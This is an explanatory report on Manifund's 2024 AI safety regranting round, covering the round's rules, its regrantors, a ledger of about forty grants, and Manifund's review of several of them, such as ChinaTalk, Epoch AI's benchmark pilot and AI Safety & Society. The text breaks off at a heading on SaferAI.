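# Manifund's 2024 AI safety regranting round: its design, grants and results

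## How regranting works and how the 2024 round was set up

Manifund is a US charity that runs a website where people post charitable projects and donors fund them. In 2023 about three quarters of the money went to technical AI safety, research that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Under its regranting programme, Manifund gives budgets to individual experts (regrantors), who recommend grants (regrants) on their own judgment. The programme has run every year since 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. The second round, in 2024, began with about $1.6 million and six regrantors, including researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the heads of three AI safety nonprofits.

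The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pioneered regranting and distributed about $100 million in six months before FTX collapsed in 2022. Manifund, then only a few months old, cited that example when it launched its own, much smaller version in 2023. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market company Manifold, and Rachel Weinberg had built the Manifund site for impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project that pay out if the project later wins a prize. They turned to regranting in May 2023, according to Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*.

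Regranting differs from ordinary grantmaking mainly in who decides. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which also funds AI safety work, members score each proposal and the fund pays for those with a high enough average, according to a comment on Manifund's launch post by someone who had worked there. A project that one member loves and the others doubt can be rejected this way. A regrantor has their own budget, so they can fund such a project alone, and they answer directly for the quality of the grant. The drawback is that a grant need not get a second opinion before it is paid. In a draft of its 2025 announcement, Manifund connected this way of deciding to hits-based giving, the practice of funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the total spending.

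### From proposal to payment

A regrant can begin when someone who needs money posts a proposal on Manifund's site, where regrantors and other donors can read it and contribute, or when a regrantor seeks out a promising person and invites them to apply. At the launch, Manifund expected most regrants to start with a conversation between the regrantor and the applicant, and to take less than two weeks from there.

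The regrantor then recommends a sum and explains why in writing. The reasons can include first-hand knowledge of the applicant that a committee reading only the proposal would lack. In the first round, in 2023, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, who later formed the research organisation Timaeus, sought money to explore developmental interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who had already mentored Hoogland and knew how he worked, became the main funder. Three other regrantors brought the total to $143,200, according to Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*.

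Before paying out a grant, Manifund's staff check that it is legal and fits the charity's mission. Registered charities and individuals qualify. Companies may qualify after further checks, but political campaigns and lobbying generally do not, because Manifund is a tax-exempt charity. Grants are not officially restricted to AI safety. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but expects to defer to its regrantors often, so in practice staff mostly check eligibility and leave regrantors to judge merit.

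Once Manifund approves the grant, it credits the sum to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it to a bank. This last stage accounts for a good part of Manifund's usefulness. Many regrants pay for travel, a change of career or some months of independent research, and the recipients have no charitable status. Most donor-advised funds, which hold money that donors have already committed to charity, pay only established charities. Manifund therefore acts as a fiscal sponsor, which means that it accepts the tax-deductible gift as a registered charity and passes the money on. It also gets the grant agreements signed and sends the bank transfers, as Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?* explains.

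Manifund says that when speed matters, the money can reach a grantee's bank less than a week after the recommendation, but payments sometimes take longer. In early 2024, when Manifund was also handling payments for the blogger Scott Alexander's ACX Grants programme, trouble with its payment processor delayed a few of those grants by four to five weeks.

### The rules and what they are for

The dated version of the rules closest to the 2024 round was on Manifund's site in March 2025. An undated and apparently older Manifund version is looser in places, so the exact wording in force when the round opened is uncertain. Both versions require every regrant to appear on the site with the names of the regrantor and the recipient, a description of the project, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. Manifund wants outsiders to be able to comment on decisions and hold regrantors to account, and it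 wants each regrantor to build a record that donors can judge.

The write-ups can also help grantees. Manifund thinks that early public comments from Hubinger and another regrantor, Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a larger funder. This is plausible, but only the SFF could confirm it.

Publishing grants also reduces grantees' privacy, as readers of the 2023 launch post pointed out. One thought that some details, such as those of a grant for medical expenses, should be visible only to donors. Another said that a grantee with a rare name loses far more privacy than a John Smith, because anyone can find the grant with a search. Chen thought that almost no information would stay private in an ideal world, but he put the chance that Manifund would change the policy within a year at about 30%. The rule that grants be public was still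 in place in March 2025. The public record of regrants therefore leaves out projects too sensitive to publish. For these, Manifund recommends the LTFF, the SFF or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the largest funder of AI safety.

Because all regrantors see the same proposals, those who like a project can each hold back to save their own budget, hoping another will fund it. The project then starts late or never. This problem is called funder chicken. A public listing could make it worse by showing regrantors who else might step in, but it could also help, because one funder's public commitment gives the others a reason to join. According to Manifund, a public commitment helped Timaeus in this way, as Weinberg and Kidd added money because of Hubinger's grant and endorsement.

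A regrantor with a six-figure budget can pay for a small project alone. This avoids a problem Manifund had in March 2024, when it gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest in projects from ACX Grants that had not received a direct grant. Most of the projects needed more than $500, so the volunteers had to coordinate or hope for outside donors, and Manifund admitted that neither went nearly as well as it could have.

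Manifund's conflict-of-interest rules let regrantors fund projects that they advise or otherwise take part in, but only in certain circumstances, and Manifund applies a more rigorous bar before it pays. It generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries. The older version of the rules allowed regrantors to give to their own projects, with extra scrutiny. Manifund does not explain the purpose of the rules. They are probably meant to preserve the expert knowledge that regranting depends on, since experts know most about the projects closest to them, while preventing regrantors from turning a charitable budget into private income.

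A personal tie also drew criticism in 2023. Weinberg, who had just married Chen, had a $50,000 budget, and an anonymous commenter objected that she was young and had no record as a grantmaker. Chen replied that he and Weinberg had budgets mainly so they would use their own product and find its faults, and he invited readers to judge her grants on their merits.

Under the last rule, Manifund asks large donors to cover a 5% fee, which goes towards its operations and salaries. On a $50,000 gift, roughly the size at which a donor can start to nominate regrantors, the fee is $2,500. Without the fee, Manifund has to raise money for these costs separately, as it was doing in January 2024, when it asked newsletter readers for donations. The older version of the rules has no such fee, so the donors behind the 2024 round may not have paid it.

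### The first round

Manifund opened its first round in 2023, planning to allocate about $2 million over six months. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million, and the rest came in smaller grants from funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Fourteen regrantors started with between $50,000 and $400,000 each. They were volunteers. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors, but Chen suspected that its scheme created bad incentives, and he postponed deciding whether to pay Manifund's. A few weeks after handing out the budgets, he reported that grantmaking was slower than expected and listed unspent money among his top concerns, but regrantors directed about $1.9 million to projects in 2023, according to Manifund's review of the year. Manifund also added Kidd as a regrantor and raised two other regrantors' budgets by $50,000 each, according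 to an early update.

### The 2024 round

Manifund announced the second round on 1 May 2024 in two sentences of a newsletter, *Manifund Q1 Retro*, which was mostly about its declining enthusiasm for impact certificates. It was renewing the programme and allocating about $1.6 million to six regrantors. It promised more details soon and hoped to add money and people during the year. It does not seem to have published a launch post like the one in 2023.

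The newsletter gives the six names and the total, but no individual budgets. The table adds a seventh regrantor, Joel Becker, and affiliations, which come mostly from Manifund's list of people on its site. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) describes Becker as a regrantor in every year of the programme.

| Regrantor | Affiliation | New in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | Chief executive of FAR AI, a research nonprofit | Probably not |
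| Dan Hendrycks | Executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | Probably not |
| Evan Hubinger | Safety researcher at Anthropic | No |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Formerly OpenAI; later an investor at Situational Awareness | Probably not |
| Ryan Kidd | Co-director of MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers | No |
| Neel Nanda | Head of the team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks | Probably |
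| Joel Becker (not in the announcement) | Evaluation of AI capabilities and risks; employer not listed | No |

The evidence for the last column is uneven. Hubinger and Kidd both made regrants in the first round. The evidence for Gleave, Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner is indirect. Manifund's 2023 application to Open Philanthropy listed FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and OpenAI among its regrantors' employers. It didn't list Google DeepMind, so Nanda is probably the newcomer, though the list ends with "and others". The roster included Becker as well as the six, and more people may have joined later in the year.

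Manifund began the 2024 round with fewer regrantors and more money for each, on average. An even split of the $1.6 million would have given each of the six about $267,000, compared with roughly $143,000 for each of the fourteen in 2023, though the real shares may have been far from even, as they were in the first round. The first round was labeled "longtermist", meaning that its grants were for the sake of the long-term future, and Manifund invited proposals on biological risks and forecasting as well as AI. The 2024 round was narrower. It was for AI safety, and all six of the announced regrantors worked in or around that field. Three of them ran nonprofits that could plausibly want such grants, so the rule on regrantors' own projects mattered more than it would have among independent researchers.

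It is unclear who paid for the round, because Manifund did not name a donor in its announcement. In 2023 it had asked Open Philanthropy for money to recruit more regrantors and raise the budgets of those who had done well, but the application does not show whether Open Philanthropy agreed. The source of the money matters to people who value regranting as a way to spread out power over funding. If Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, supplied it, the regrantors added independent judgment but the programme still depended on that funder.

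The round's end date also has to be inferred. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* dates the 2025 cycle from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, so regrants from the first three months of 2025 most likely came out of the 2024 budgets.

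## What the regrantors funded

Public records link 41 regrants, worth $936,440 in total, to the 2024 budgets. Just over half were for $5,000 or less, while the three largest made up 59% of the money. The real total was probably nearer $1 million, because the records contain little information about Hubinger's grants.

### Which grants count

This section covers regrants made from Manifund's 2024 budgets before April 2025, when the next cycle began. Three regrantors' accounts on Manifund's site show what they received and spent. Nanda and Kidd each received $250,000 and Gleave received $225,000, all in about spring 2024. If the announced total of $1.6 million is right, Hendrycks, Hubinger and Aschenbrenner had about $875,000 between them. The table includes grants from Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner that Manifund or the recipient has described.

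Becker, the seventh person on the roster, received no new budget between 2023 and 2025. His last small grants before the gap, made around the start of 2024, came from first-round money.

Kidd made eight more grants, worth $69,100, in April and May 2025, before his next budget arrived. They came from his 2024 money, but Manifund counts them in its 2025 cycle, and the table leaves them out. Hendrycks's $250,000 grant has no known date. It equals the budgets that Nanda and Kidd received, so it may have used up his whole 2024 allocation.

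The table also leaves out other money that Manifund handled in 2024, such as ACX Grants and EA Community Choice. The latter gave Nanda and Kidd $600 each to donate.

### The ledger

Most dates are approximate because the accounts show only roughly how long ago each payment was made. "Field-building" covers courses, fellowships, workspaces and guides to the field. Where a project received two payments, the table shows the total.

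| Project | Kind of work | Regrantor | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety & Society, a publication of the Center for AI Safety | Outreach | Hendrycks | $250,000 | Unknown |
| Pilot of a new benchmark, Epoch AI | Benchmark | Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | January 2025 |
| General support, SaferAI | Policy | Gleave | $100,000 | February 2025 |
| Independent research on sparse autoencoders | Research | Nanda | $55,000 | Summer 2024 |
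| Developmental interpretability, Timaeus | Research | Gleave | $50,000 | Summer 2024 |
| AI safety textbook | Field-building | Kidd | $39,000 | Spring 2024 |
| Communications strategy and career change, Alex Lintz | Outreach | Gleave | $38,952 | Summer 2024 |
| General support, PIBBSS | Field-building | Kidd | $25,000 | Autumn 2024 |
| AI policy project, since deleted from the site | Policy | Kidd | $20,000 | Summer 2024 |
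| Computing for four MATS researchers | Research | Nanda | $16,047 | Summer 2024 |
| Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, Australia | Field-building | Kidd | $14,901 | Winter 2024–25 |
| Sparse feature circuits | Research | Nanda | $11,000 | Summer 2024 |
| Unfaithful chain-of-thought, one month's research | Research | Nanda | $11,000 | Winter 2024–25 |
| Two researchers' move to Montreal | Research | Gleave | $10,000 | Summer 2024 |
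| Evaluation of unlearning techniques | Research | Kidd | $10,000 | Summer 2024 |
| Shallow review of AI safety 2024 | Field-building | Nanda, Kidd | $9,000 | Autumn 2024 |
| AI, Animals and Digital Minds, two conferences | Other | Kidd | $9,000 | Summer and autumn 2024 |
| Athena 2.0, a mentoring programme | Field-building | Kidd | $8,000 | Autumn 2024 |
| Documentary on SB 1047, a California AI bill | Outreach | Kidd | $6,000 | Autumn 2024 |
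| Sydney AI Safety Hub | Field-building | Kidd | $5,167 | Winter 2024–25 |
| AI safety field-building in Warsaw | Field-building | Nanda | $5,124 | Winter 2024–25 |
| Market alternatives for a world with advanced AI | Other | Kidd | $5,000 | Summer 2024 |
| Course on existential risk from AI | Field-building | Kidd | $5,000 | Autumn 2024 |
| Sentinel, first quarter of 2025 | Other | Kidd | $5,000 | Autumn 2024 |
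| Informing the public about the trajectory of AI | Outreach | Nanda | $5,000 | Winter 2024–25 |
| Open-source sparse autoencoders, Tom McGrath | Research | Nanda | $4,000 | May 2024 |
| Video explainers and podcasts on AI alignment | Outreach | Kidd | $4,000 | Autumn 2024 |
| Symposium on worst-case pandemics | Other | Kidd | $4,000 | Summer 2024 |
| Dataset of unfaithful chains of thought | Research | Nanda | $2,000 | Winter 2024–25 |
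| Calibration City, a check on forecasting sites | Other | Kidd | $2,000 | Autumn 2024 |
| Travel to the FAccT conference | Research | Gleave | $1,650 | Summer 2024 |
| Tests of messages about AI risk | Outreach | Kidd | $1,529 | Autumn 2024 |
| Travel to the ICLR conference | Research | Gleave | $1,500 | Spring 2024 |
| Animal Advocacy Strategy Forum | Other | Kidd | $1,000 | Autumn 2024 |
| Travel to a decision theory conference | Research | Kidd | $820 | Autumn 2024 |
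| Graduate school application fee | Field-building | Kidd | $500 | Summer 2024 |
| Metaculus and GiveWell forecasting tournament | Other | Kidd | $250 | Winter 2024–25 |

The date of the Epoch AI grant comes from Epoch AI's own list of donors, *Support us*. The SaferAI grant is consistent with the $122,898 that Gleave's account held in late 2024.

Hubinger made at least two grants that may belong in the table. According to Manifund, he and Becker together gave the newsletter ChinaTalk about $38,000 between September 2023 and August 2024. Becker's account shows $17,550 of that, so Hubinger gave roughly $20,000, at least part of it in 2024. Hubinger also funded the MATS programme, but Manifund doesn't give the amount or date. MATS received single payments of $150,000 in 2023 and $80,000 in spring 2024, and either could be his.

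Manifund requires regrants to be public, but a $20,000 grant on Kidd's account is now listed only as a deleted project. In April 2025, the listing still had a title about AI policy.

### Totals and unspent money

As a rough check, Manifund's dashboard shows $5.1 million in regrants across all years. Subtracting $2.0 million for the 2025 cycle, $1.9 million for 2023 and a $190,000 grant from January 2024 leaves about $1 million for the 2024 round. The totals are rounded, so this could be off by $100,000 or more, but it suggests that Hubinger's missing grants are too small to change this account much.

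It also suggests that more than a third of the $1.6 million was still unspent when the 2025 cycle began. The three accounts support this. At the end of March 2025, Nanda had $132,829 left from his 2024 budget, Kidd had $82,833 and Gleave probably had $22,898, together a third of what they had received. Nanda's later payments and present balance add up only if he kept the remainder, so the unspent money remained available for later grants.

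Slow spending had been a bigger problem in the first round, at least for Gleave. He spent $35,530 of his $400,000 budget, and Manifund took back the remaining $364,470 at about the time it issued his new budget. Some of the 2024 money may therefore have been reused from the first round.

### A few large grants and many small ones

The median regrant was $5,000, while the mean was about $22,800, mostly because of three grants totaling $550,000 to AI Safety & Society, Epoch AI and SaferAI. Manifund later questioned all three as uses of regranting. They make up 59% of the $936,440 in the table and 55% of the estimated $1 million. They equal 34% of the announced $1.6 million, which includes unspent money. If Hendrycks's undated grant came from an earlier budget and is excluded, the other two large grants still make up 44% of the remaining table total.

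Counting grants gives a different picture of the round's funding than counting dollars. Kidd made 23 of the 41 grants, but they totaled less than the single grant to Epoch AI.

The three large grants also change the split by kind of work. With them, outreach received 33% of the money, the benchmark 21%, technical research 18%, policy 13% and field-building 12%. Without them, technical research received the most, at 45%, followed by field-building at 29%. These shares are approximate, since many projects fit more than one category.

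Much of the research money came from Nanda, who funded work in his own specialty, the inner workings of neural networks. He granted $70,000 for work with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler parts that researchers can try to interpret. The smallest autoencoder grant, $4,000, went to Tom McGrath in May 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding for AI safety comms strategy & career transition support*. Nanda gave another $13,000 to studies of unfaithful chain-of-thought, where the reasoning a model writes down does not reflect how it reached its answer. Manifund says that mentoring early-career researchers helped him find grants to make.

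### The WMDP grant

In January 2024, Hendrycks granted $190,000 for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which tests whether AI models have dangerous knowledge. The grant is not in the table, where it would have been the third largest. It came about three months before the known 2024 budgets, so it most likely used first-round money.

A PhD student and an undergraduate ran the WMDP project and used the grant to pay consultants, who helped write about 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlearning researchers, who try to remove particular knowledge from trained models, can use the questions to check whether a method has worked. Manifund calls WMDP the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in unlearning research.

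That is a clear result for the price, though another funder might have paid for the questions. When Manifund reviewed its grants in 2025, Hendrycks argued that WMDP was a better example to judge than AI Safety & Society, which had launched only weeks before. According to Manifund, he saw the two grants as similar in kind, but WMDP had had more time to produce results. WMDP is evidence of Hendrycks's good judgment, but it is not one of the results of the 2024 round.

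### The reasons behind some of the other grants

Gleave's $50,000 grant to Timaeus was based more on confidence in its team than in its theory. According to *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus already had about six months of funding and wanted to extend that to about a year. It planned to apply its research on how structure forms inside neural networks to practical safety problems and eventually to build tests based on understanding a model's internals.

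Gleave wrote that Timaeus had quickly built a strong team and helped popularize this kind of research. But he had not studied its work in depth and did not understand the underlying mathematics well enough to judge it. He had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice, so he asked others not to defer to him on this point. He expected Timaeus to notice and change course if the approach failed.

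Gleave also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally about once a month, and that its founder worked in an office run by Gleave's organisation, which might earn a little money if Timaeus grew.

Timaeus asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. Gleave supplied most of that money, but only 7% of the amount requested. According to Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), Timaeus did not try to finish all four planned projects, partly because it lacked money and partly because its priorities changed. The UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and the SFF helped cover the rest of its costs. The work on tests led to a project that Timaeus never published, and the work later contributed to a paper. Because Timaeus had several funders, it is hard to say how much of this depended on Gleave.

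Kidd's largest grant was $39,000 for a free online textbook on AI safety. He thought the field should grow 10 to 100 times over the next 10 to 20 years and that student groups needed ready-made courses to support that growth. One author had tried out material with several university groups, and the grant would let the other start full-time work for six months. Kidd thought Open Philanthropy and the LTFF were relatively unlikely to fund the book. His main worries were that he did not know the second author or the proposed editor well, and that the book would eventually need a permanent home and long-term funding.

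Kidd explained the sum by comparing his budget with the previous year's. He had five times as much to give as in 2023, so he asked whether the textbook was better than a project that would have deserved $7,800 from his old budget, and he thought it probably was. This is a sensible way to spread a fixed budget, but it makes a regrantor's standards depend on the budget's size, so the same project can qualify for funding in one year and not in another.

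Kidd was less sure that his $25,000 for PIBBSS made a difference, calling the grant "not very counterfactual" given the project's large budget and track record. PIBBSS helps experienced academics from other sciences move into AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he praised its record of recruiting such people and its support for speculative research that might matter if mainstream approaches fail. He gave the minimum the project would accept, leaving time for other donors to consider it.

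Kidd made better use of his local knowledge in his Australian grants. He is Australian, had attended local conferences for five years and thought he knew the country's talent better than other funders did. He paid the full $14,901 for a weekend version of an established AI safety engineering course, for people who could not leave their jobs for a month in the UK. It would cost about $460 to $600 per participant. He also advised the organisation behind the course, without pay, and later gave it $5,167 for two months of urgently needed office space in Sydney.

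Regrantors sometimes paid for only part of a project. Kidd wanted to support the sessions on the possible sentience of AI systems at a 2024 conference on AI and animals. He estimated that these were a quarter of all the sessions, so he gave $1,500, a quarter of the $5,500 cost rounded up. He thought donors interested in animal welfare could pay for the rest.

Gleave's $38,952 grant to Alex Lintz was unusual because it mostly paid for work already done. Lintz had started an organisation to work on AI safety communications, but it failed, and funding he had good reason to expect fell through. Gleave generally opposes funding work retroactively, but made an exception because of these circumstances and because he wanted Lintz to be able to try again. The grant could not change the earlier work, so its counterfactual effect depends on what Lintz did next.

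## Five grants that Manifund examined

In spring 2025, as the next round of budgets went out, Manifund published a review of six regrants. Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined the staff from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, wrote the verdicts, and Austin Chen added notes. Richardson praised three of the grants and thought the other three were a poor fit for regranting. The first grant to Timaeus dates from 2023. The 2024 round funded the other five, in whole or in part.

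Richardson called his verdicts low-confidence. He was judging whether each grant needed a regrantor or whether another funder could have made it just as well, not whether the money did good. Chen stressed that the three doubtful grants were not bad and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. Still, the two grants Richardson praised received about $29,000 from the 2024 budgets, and the three he doubted received $550,000.

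### Shallow Review of AI Safety 2024

In 2023 Gavin Leech, a forecaster who founded the research firm Arb, tried with a collaborator to summarise every active AI safety project, including its staff, funding, results and why it was expected to help. They checked their summaries with a couple of dozen researchers. They ended up unpaid because nobody would fund the work retroactively. Leech says that the careers charity 80,000 Hours uses the result as a standard introduction to the field.

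In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech asked donors to fund an update and offered three versions. For $8,000 he would spend 80 hours skimming everything, keep the old categories and let readers correct mistakes in the comments. For $13,000 he would check details more carefully and write more commentary. The $17,000 version would also cover academic work and include a polished report for policymakers.

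Neel Nanda paid for the $8,000 version. He thought newcomers would benefit mostly from a plain list of research areas and links, and Leech had persuaded him that the old post still had enough readers to be worth updating. He was not convinced that much had changed since 2023. He expected the cheaper version to have more errors, but thought commenters would find most of them and that even an expensive version would have some. Ryan Kidd added $1,000.

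According to Manifund, the project then received another $12,000 from other donors on its site and $5,000 from Open Philanthropy. This brought the total to $26,000, which was $9,000 more than the most expensive version cost. The project page shows that the surplus came from a single late gift of $10,000, included in the $12,000, which Leech planned to spend partly on a 2025 edition.

| Source | Sum |
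|---|---|
| Nanda | $8,000 |
| Kidd | $1,000 |
| Smaller donors on Manifund's site | About $2,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | $5,000 |
| Late gift from one donor | $10,000 |

Subtracting the late gift leaves the $2,000. That roughly fits a comment by Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy, who wrote that Leech had already raised about $10,000 when Putz came across the project. Open Philanthropy's $5,000 went to Arb, according to its *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*.

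Richardson credits the regrants with attracting the other donors, but Putz said he learned of the project from a post by Chen on the Effective Altruism Forum. Chen was already writing that post when Nanda's money arrived. Putz also pointed out that the review would have been eligible for one of Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals, so Leech might have raised the money there if he had known to apply. The regrants probably let Leech start sooner, and Chen's publicity brought in at least some of the remaining money.

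The new review came out in December 2024. Richardson thought it was about as thorough as the first, but it received roughly half as many upvotes on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and the site did not curate it. The report for policymakers never appeared. Richardson says this is because Open Philanthropy decided not to fund it, but that explanation is incomplete, since Leech had by then raised more than the full version was supposed to cost.

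Richardson found this slightly disappointing but would have endorsed the grant even if he had known the result. He remembered wanting to work on AI safety in 2022 without knowing where to start, and thought such a guide would have helped him. Upvotes are also a poor measure of a reference work, because people may consult it for months without voting. Nanda was less optimistic than Richardson that the grant had been particularly good. The review does not give his reasons, but they may have included his doubts about how much had changed since 2023.

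Leech later funded a whole new edition through Manifund, calling it an important resource for people entering the field. He disclosed that he had run the earlier editions and said that neither he nor Arb would take any of the money. He also thought people still needed to do the work, because an AI-generated set of categories had turned out badly the year before.

### ChinaTalk

ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US-China relations. When its founder, Jordan Schneider, applied in 2023, it had 26,000 subscribers, a part-time staff, a budget of $35,000 a year and no outside funding. Manifund's *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI* shows that he asked for $150,000 so that he could give up corporate consulting and hire a full-time researcher, at $85,000, to cover China and AI safety.

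Joel Becker was the first to fund the podcast. He had long been a listener and could not understand why such a good source had so little funding. He worried that other funders knew something he didn't, and he found the proposal unfocused.

Schneider answered most of Becker's questions on a call. Philanthropists avoided China because they lacked expertise or feared political trouble, and people in effective altruism were nervous about anything that resembled an AI race. Schneider had also only recently begun to look for grants. Becker learned on the call that the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser was enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider such small grants. Schneider had left this out of his proposal, which Becker took as evidence that Schneider was bad at writing proposals and was not trying to manipulate donors. Becker then consulted two people he trusted, including a China expert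 who had once been mildly skeptical of Schneider's technical knowledge, and both supported the grant.

He offered $10,000 and wrote that ChinaTalk was perhaps the best opportunity on Manifund at that point. When he added $5,000 some months later, he was "more bearish" but still broadly agreed with his earlier reasoning.

Becker and Evan Hubinger together gave roughly $38,000, but only Hubinger's part belongs to the 2024 round. Schneider's Manifund account shows that Becker's gifts had all arrived by early 2024 and that a single payment of $20,000, which must be Hubinger's, followed in about August. The date suggests that the payment came from Hubinger's 2024 budget. The table of regrants above doesn't include this payment, which would raise the known total for the round to $956,440.

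ChinaTalk grew quickly after the first grant. By spring 2025 it had 51,000 subscribers and a team of six, and in 2026 Manifund wrote that ChinaTalk had five full-time staff. ChinaTalk now lists Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures and Anthropic among its past funders. It covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before its sudden fame alarmed Western investors in January 2025, and published an English translation of an interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Richardson, who used to trade on prediction markets, thought he could have made a lot of money from this early warning.

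The regrants explain only some of this growth. ChinaTalk's audience had grown by 140% in the year before Schneider applied, but took about a year and a half to double after the first grant, so growth slowed. Schneider received a quarter of what he asked for, which was not enough to hire the researcher. He also left $7,567 of the earlier gifts on Manifund's site until Hubinger's grant arrived, so he may not have needed that part urgently.

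The first grants also did not bring ChinaTalk other large donors right away. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker wrote that most of his grantees later received significant funding from others, with ChinaTalk the notable exception at that point. The most plausible effect of the regrants is that Schneider could spend less time on consulting, as Manifund describes.

Richardson thought this was what regranting should do, because Becker had found good work that other funders avoided for reasons unrelated to its quality. He only wished that ChinaTalk had received more money sooner. Schneider evidently commented under the review to thank Becker, Hubinger and Manifund for taking a chance on him. ChinaTalk is the only one of the five grants that Manifund included in its 2026 list of successful regrants.

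### Epoch AI's benchmark pilot

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI progress and builds benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI models. Aschenbrenner gave it $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark, under the title *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The public proposal is only a few sentences long, for confidentiality. The money would pay for access to AI models, people to label data, a software engineer and part of the researchers' salaries.

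Leopold Aschenbrenner thought good benchmarks could help people forecast when AI would reach AGI, and especially when it could automate AI research. Credible forecasts would help policymakers prepare, in his view. He admired Epoch AI's earlier work, including its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and had reviewed a confidential budget. His main reservations were that the pilot might not work and that Epoch AI had other funding, though none for this project.

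Chen approved the grant but admitted that the write-up was less detailed than Manifund liked. He thought it was reasonable that Epoch AI did not want competitors to publish the idea first. He expected Epoch AI to say more once the benchmark was out, and relayed Aschenbrenner's estimate of spring for the pilot and summer for the full version.

Richardson objected to the secrecy because other funders could not tell whether the project deserved their support, and other researchers learned nothing about the work. He also thought $200,000 was a lot for one regrantor to spend on one project. He preferred many smaller grants, or a large one backed by several regrantors, like the grant to Timaeus. But he accepted that a pilot was the kind of early work that regranting should support.

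His third objection was that Epoch AI already had large funders. He wondered whether they and Epoch AI's leaders had left the pilot unfunded because they considered it less valuable than the organisation's other work. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $4.1 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and a total of $1 million for general support from two other donors in January 2025, the same month as the regrant. Epoch AI could therefore probably have found $200,000 for a project it considered urgent. But the pilot may have gone unfunded because the idea was too new to be in the budget, not because Epoch AI's leaders thought little of it.

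The last objection was that the benchmark might speed up AI development. Companies increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. This requires many hard problems with answers that a computer can check, and a new benchmark can help supply them. Richardson pointed out that OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and had exclusive access to all but a reserved set of its problems. He inferred that the company expected to benefit, through either faster progress or good publicity. He thought faster progress made a global catastrophe more likely, though he acknowledged that people disagree about this.

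Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may advance AI, because it chooses them for what they teach the public, and it is neutral on whether advancing AI is good for the world. The danger in this case depends largely on who owns the problems and who can train on them, which neither the proposal nor Chen's note covers. Kidd suggested to one critic in early 2025 that anyone concerned should welcome funding for Epoch AI through Manifund, since it would make the organisation less dependent on OpenAI. This is a fair point if the grant replaced money from OpenAI, but not if it was additional.

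It is still unclear what became of the pilot. As of December 2026, Epoch AI describes it only as a "pilot for new benchmark" in its list of funders, and the project page on Manifund's site has no results. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses two of its newer benchmarks. One, MirrorCode, consists of long programming tasks and would fit Aschenbrenner's interest in automated AI research, but there is no known link between it and the pilot. The other, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses unsolved research problems in mathematics. Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot for it in December 2025, so it is probably a different project.

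Aschenbrenner had warned that the pilot might fail, and perhaps it did. Either way, the expected release date passed more than a year ago, and fear of being scooped no longer seems a good reason to say nothing. Richardson's objection to the secrecy is therefore stronger than when he made it.

### AI Safety & Society

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wanted to start a publication in which prominent thinkers would explain AI safety to a wide audience. According to Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, the publication would fill a gap between social media, which is fast but informal, and academic journals, which are rigorous but slow. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, gave the project $250,000 from his regranting budget. He also advised it and became editor-in-chief when it launched as AI Frontiers, about two weeks before Manifund's review.

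Richardson was impressed by the first articles and thought the grant was a reasonable use of money, but he objected to a regrantor funding his own organisation. Donors who trusted Hendrycks for his work at CAIS could give to CAIS directly. Regranting is meant to draw on a regrantor's ability to find good projects elsewhere, which this grant did not do. Richardson did not want to ban such grants, which Manifund's rules allow with extra scrutiny, but he thought they called for more skepticism. He also conceded that if AI Frontiers had a big effect, the way it was funded might come to seem unimportant.

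Hendrycks replied that his older WMDP grant would have been a better example, and Manifund later put WMDP on its 2026 list of successes. He was right that nobody could judge the results of AI Frontiers after two weeks. But Richardson had objected that donors did not need a regrantor to fund the site, and even excellent articles would not answer that objection.

The comparison with WMDP is also imperfect. The students who ran that project may have had few other ways to raise the money, whereas CAIS was an established organisation with a well-known director who could approach donors himself. The grant made a large difference only if CAIS could not have raised the money elsewhere, or would have launched the site much later without it. In Manifund's summary of his reply, Hendrycks does not address this.

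It is unclear how many people read AI Frontiers in 2026 or whether it has influenced anyone. It is not on Manifund's 2026 list, but most of the grants on that list date from 2023 and have had much longer to show results.

### SaferAI

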